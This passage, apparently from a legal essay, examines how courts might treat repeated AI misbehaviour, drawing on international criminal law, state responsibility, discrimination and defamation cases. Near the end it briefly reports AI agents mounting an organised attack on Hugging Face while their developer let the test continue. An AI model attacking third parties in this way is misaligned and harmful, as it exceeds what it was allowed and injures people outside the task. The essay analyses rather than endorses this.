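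None of these tests uses a percentage. A few connected acts can be a practice if superiors ignored them, while a larger number of unconnected acts might not be if the authorities punished each one. This is closer to a safeguards rule than to a rate rule, although an act rule still governs the underlying violations.

### One killing as a crime against humanity

The Statute of the International Criminal Court defines crimes against humanity as murder, torture and other listed acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must involve multiple acts and follow or further the policy of a state or organisation. The accused must know about the attack but need only have committed one of the acts. In its 1997 *Tadić* judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia confirmed that a single act can be enough if it is part of such an attack.

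A soldier who kills one villager during such an attack can therefore be guilty of a crime against humanity, while someone who kills ten people for private reasons is guilty of ten ordinary murders. Killing is a crime in both cases, but the attack determines the type of crime and can give an international court jurisdiction.

In the *Kunarac* case (2002), the same tribunal's appeal judges said "systematic" refers to the organised nature of the violence and "the improbability of their random occurrence". This resembles the reasoning about standard deviations, but nobody calculates a probability. When soldiers in several villages kill people in the same way on the same day, a common plan is much more likely than coincidence.

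Independent people rarely commit the same unusual wrong by chance, so repetition suggests coordination. That inference is much weaker for copies of an AI model, which share the same weights and will repeat the same rare act at a fairly steady rate without any plan. Ten sets of chlorine instructions a day would therefore be almost no evidence that anyone wanted them to appear.

International criminal law is also reluctant to treat inaction as a policy. The court's rules on the elements of crimes allow this only in exceptional circumstances, when officials deliberately fail to act in order to encourage the attack. Prosecutors can't infer such a policy from inaction alone. A developer that leaves a known fault in place to save money would not meet this test, but it might well meet the test for official tolerance.

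Superiors can be liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. A military commander is responsible if he knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. For civilian superiors, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A court couldn't apply this rule directly to a company and its model, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and crimes of this kind require a state of mind. But the two standards of knowledge would be a useful starting point for an AI statute.

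### Breaches made up of many acts

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts often rely on them, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a single act or omission makes a state responsible if it is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Whether intent matters depends on the obligation.

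Article 15 covers obligations that forbid a series of acts as a whole, as the prohibition of apartheid does. The breach occurs when the series becomes long enough, but it then extends back to the first act. Suppose an AI treaty forbade "repeated" cyberattacks by government agents, and a tribunal decided that five were enough. The fifth attack would complete the breach, and a victim of the first attack could then point to a breach that began that day. Each attack might also violate another rule. Attacks before the treaty took effect wouldn't count towards the five, just as earlier hiring didn't count against the Hazelwood district.

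A limit on a behaviour rate would fit this model poorly. A system's probability of misbehaving can exceed the limit before its first prohibited act, so no particular event completes the breach. Drafters who wanted to use Article 15 would do better to limit the number of acts in a given period.

Article 40 adds consequences for serious breaches of *peremptory norms*, the few rules that states can't set aside by agreement, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. A breach is serious if it involves a "gross or systematic" failure to meet the obligation. "Gross" refers to the intensity of the violation, so a single act could qualify if it were terrible enough. Other states must then cooperate to end the breach and may not recognise the resulting situation as lawful. A material breach has a different consequence, which is that it allows a party to end or suspend a treaty.

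An ordinary AI treaty would not create a peremptory norm, because the international community of states as a whole must accept such a norm. A state would not normally be responsible for each output of a private company's model. It would be more likely to breach the treaty by failing to regulate the company as required.

### What counts as tolerance by a developer?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense, so the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies that design and use them responsible. This approach avoids asking what a model meant by an unlikely token. It works well for negligence or product safety, but less well for laws that require intent.

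Under US discrimination law since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer's neutral test can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate, provided it excludes one group disproportionately and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job. In May 2025, a federal judge in California provisionally allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to bring a collective claim of this kind against the software company Workday. She treated the company's alleged use of AI recommendations as a common policy affecting all of them, without deciding whether it had discriminated. Claimants can therefore point to shared software as the common policy, where they would otherwise have to find one in a manager's instructions.

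The law professor Eugene Volokh gives knowledge a larger role in judging harmful statements. His *Large Libel Models?* (2023) discusses chatbots that invent crimes and attribute them to real people. The company usually doesn't know about a falsehood when its model first produces it. If the victim reports it, the company makes no reasonable effort to block it, and the model repeats it, Volokh thinks the company could be liable for knowingly or recklessly publishing a falsehood. He also considers claims for negligent design, which would not depend on such a report.

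In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered a single false statement by ChatGPT, which had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including the warnings the journalist had seen. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was at fault merely for running a system it knew could make mistakes. On that reasoning, a general awareness that models sometimes fail does not amount to tolerance.

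A provider can have quite specific knowledge of its system's failures. One that has measured 12 prohibited outputs per 100,000 replies knows roughly how many will occur next month. One that has received a prompt that reliably produces such outputs can reproduce the failure, which matters under the EU's ban on intimate images. The second provider usually has the weaker excuse because it can test a repair immediately, while the first may have to retrain the model to reduce the rate.

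How much a repair would disrupt the service should matter too. Suppose a provider with ten events a day could add a filter that removes 99% of them but delays each reply by a tenth of a second. If it decides against the filter, it has in effect chosen to let about 300 events a month continue instead of three, which is tolerance in the human rights sense. If the only remedy is to withdraw a service that millions of people use, failing to act is much less clearly wrong for defamatory replies, though it would be indefensible for effective help with biological weapons.

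Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there would be no war criminal to punish. She proposes making the state that used the weapon pay compensation. A similar approach would suit most AI systems, with compensation for a single act that nobody intended and punishment for people who knowingly let the behaviour continue.

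The attack on Hugging Face shows why a court should base a finding of tolerance on the company's conduct rather than the model's. The agents' attack was organised in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI had not ordered it. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, which is better evidence against OpenAI, although the company's later repairs would count in its defence.

Like an act rule, a rule based on actual knowledge would reward developers that measure nothing. The human rights court avoids this by treating a refusal to investigate as tolerance, and an AI law could do the same for a provider that ignores repeated complaints or keeps no logs. Orders like those under Title VII would also help, because a judge who finds a pattern can require records and regular reports without first identifying every victim. For an AI provider, such an order could require a monthly behaviour rate measured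 on a secret set of prompts. Any later failure to act on those figures would be much easier to prove.
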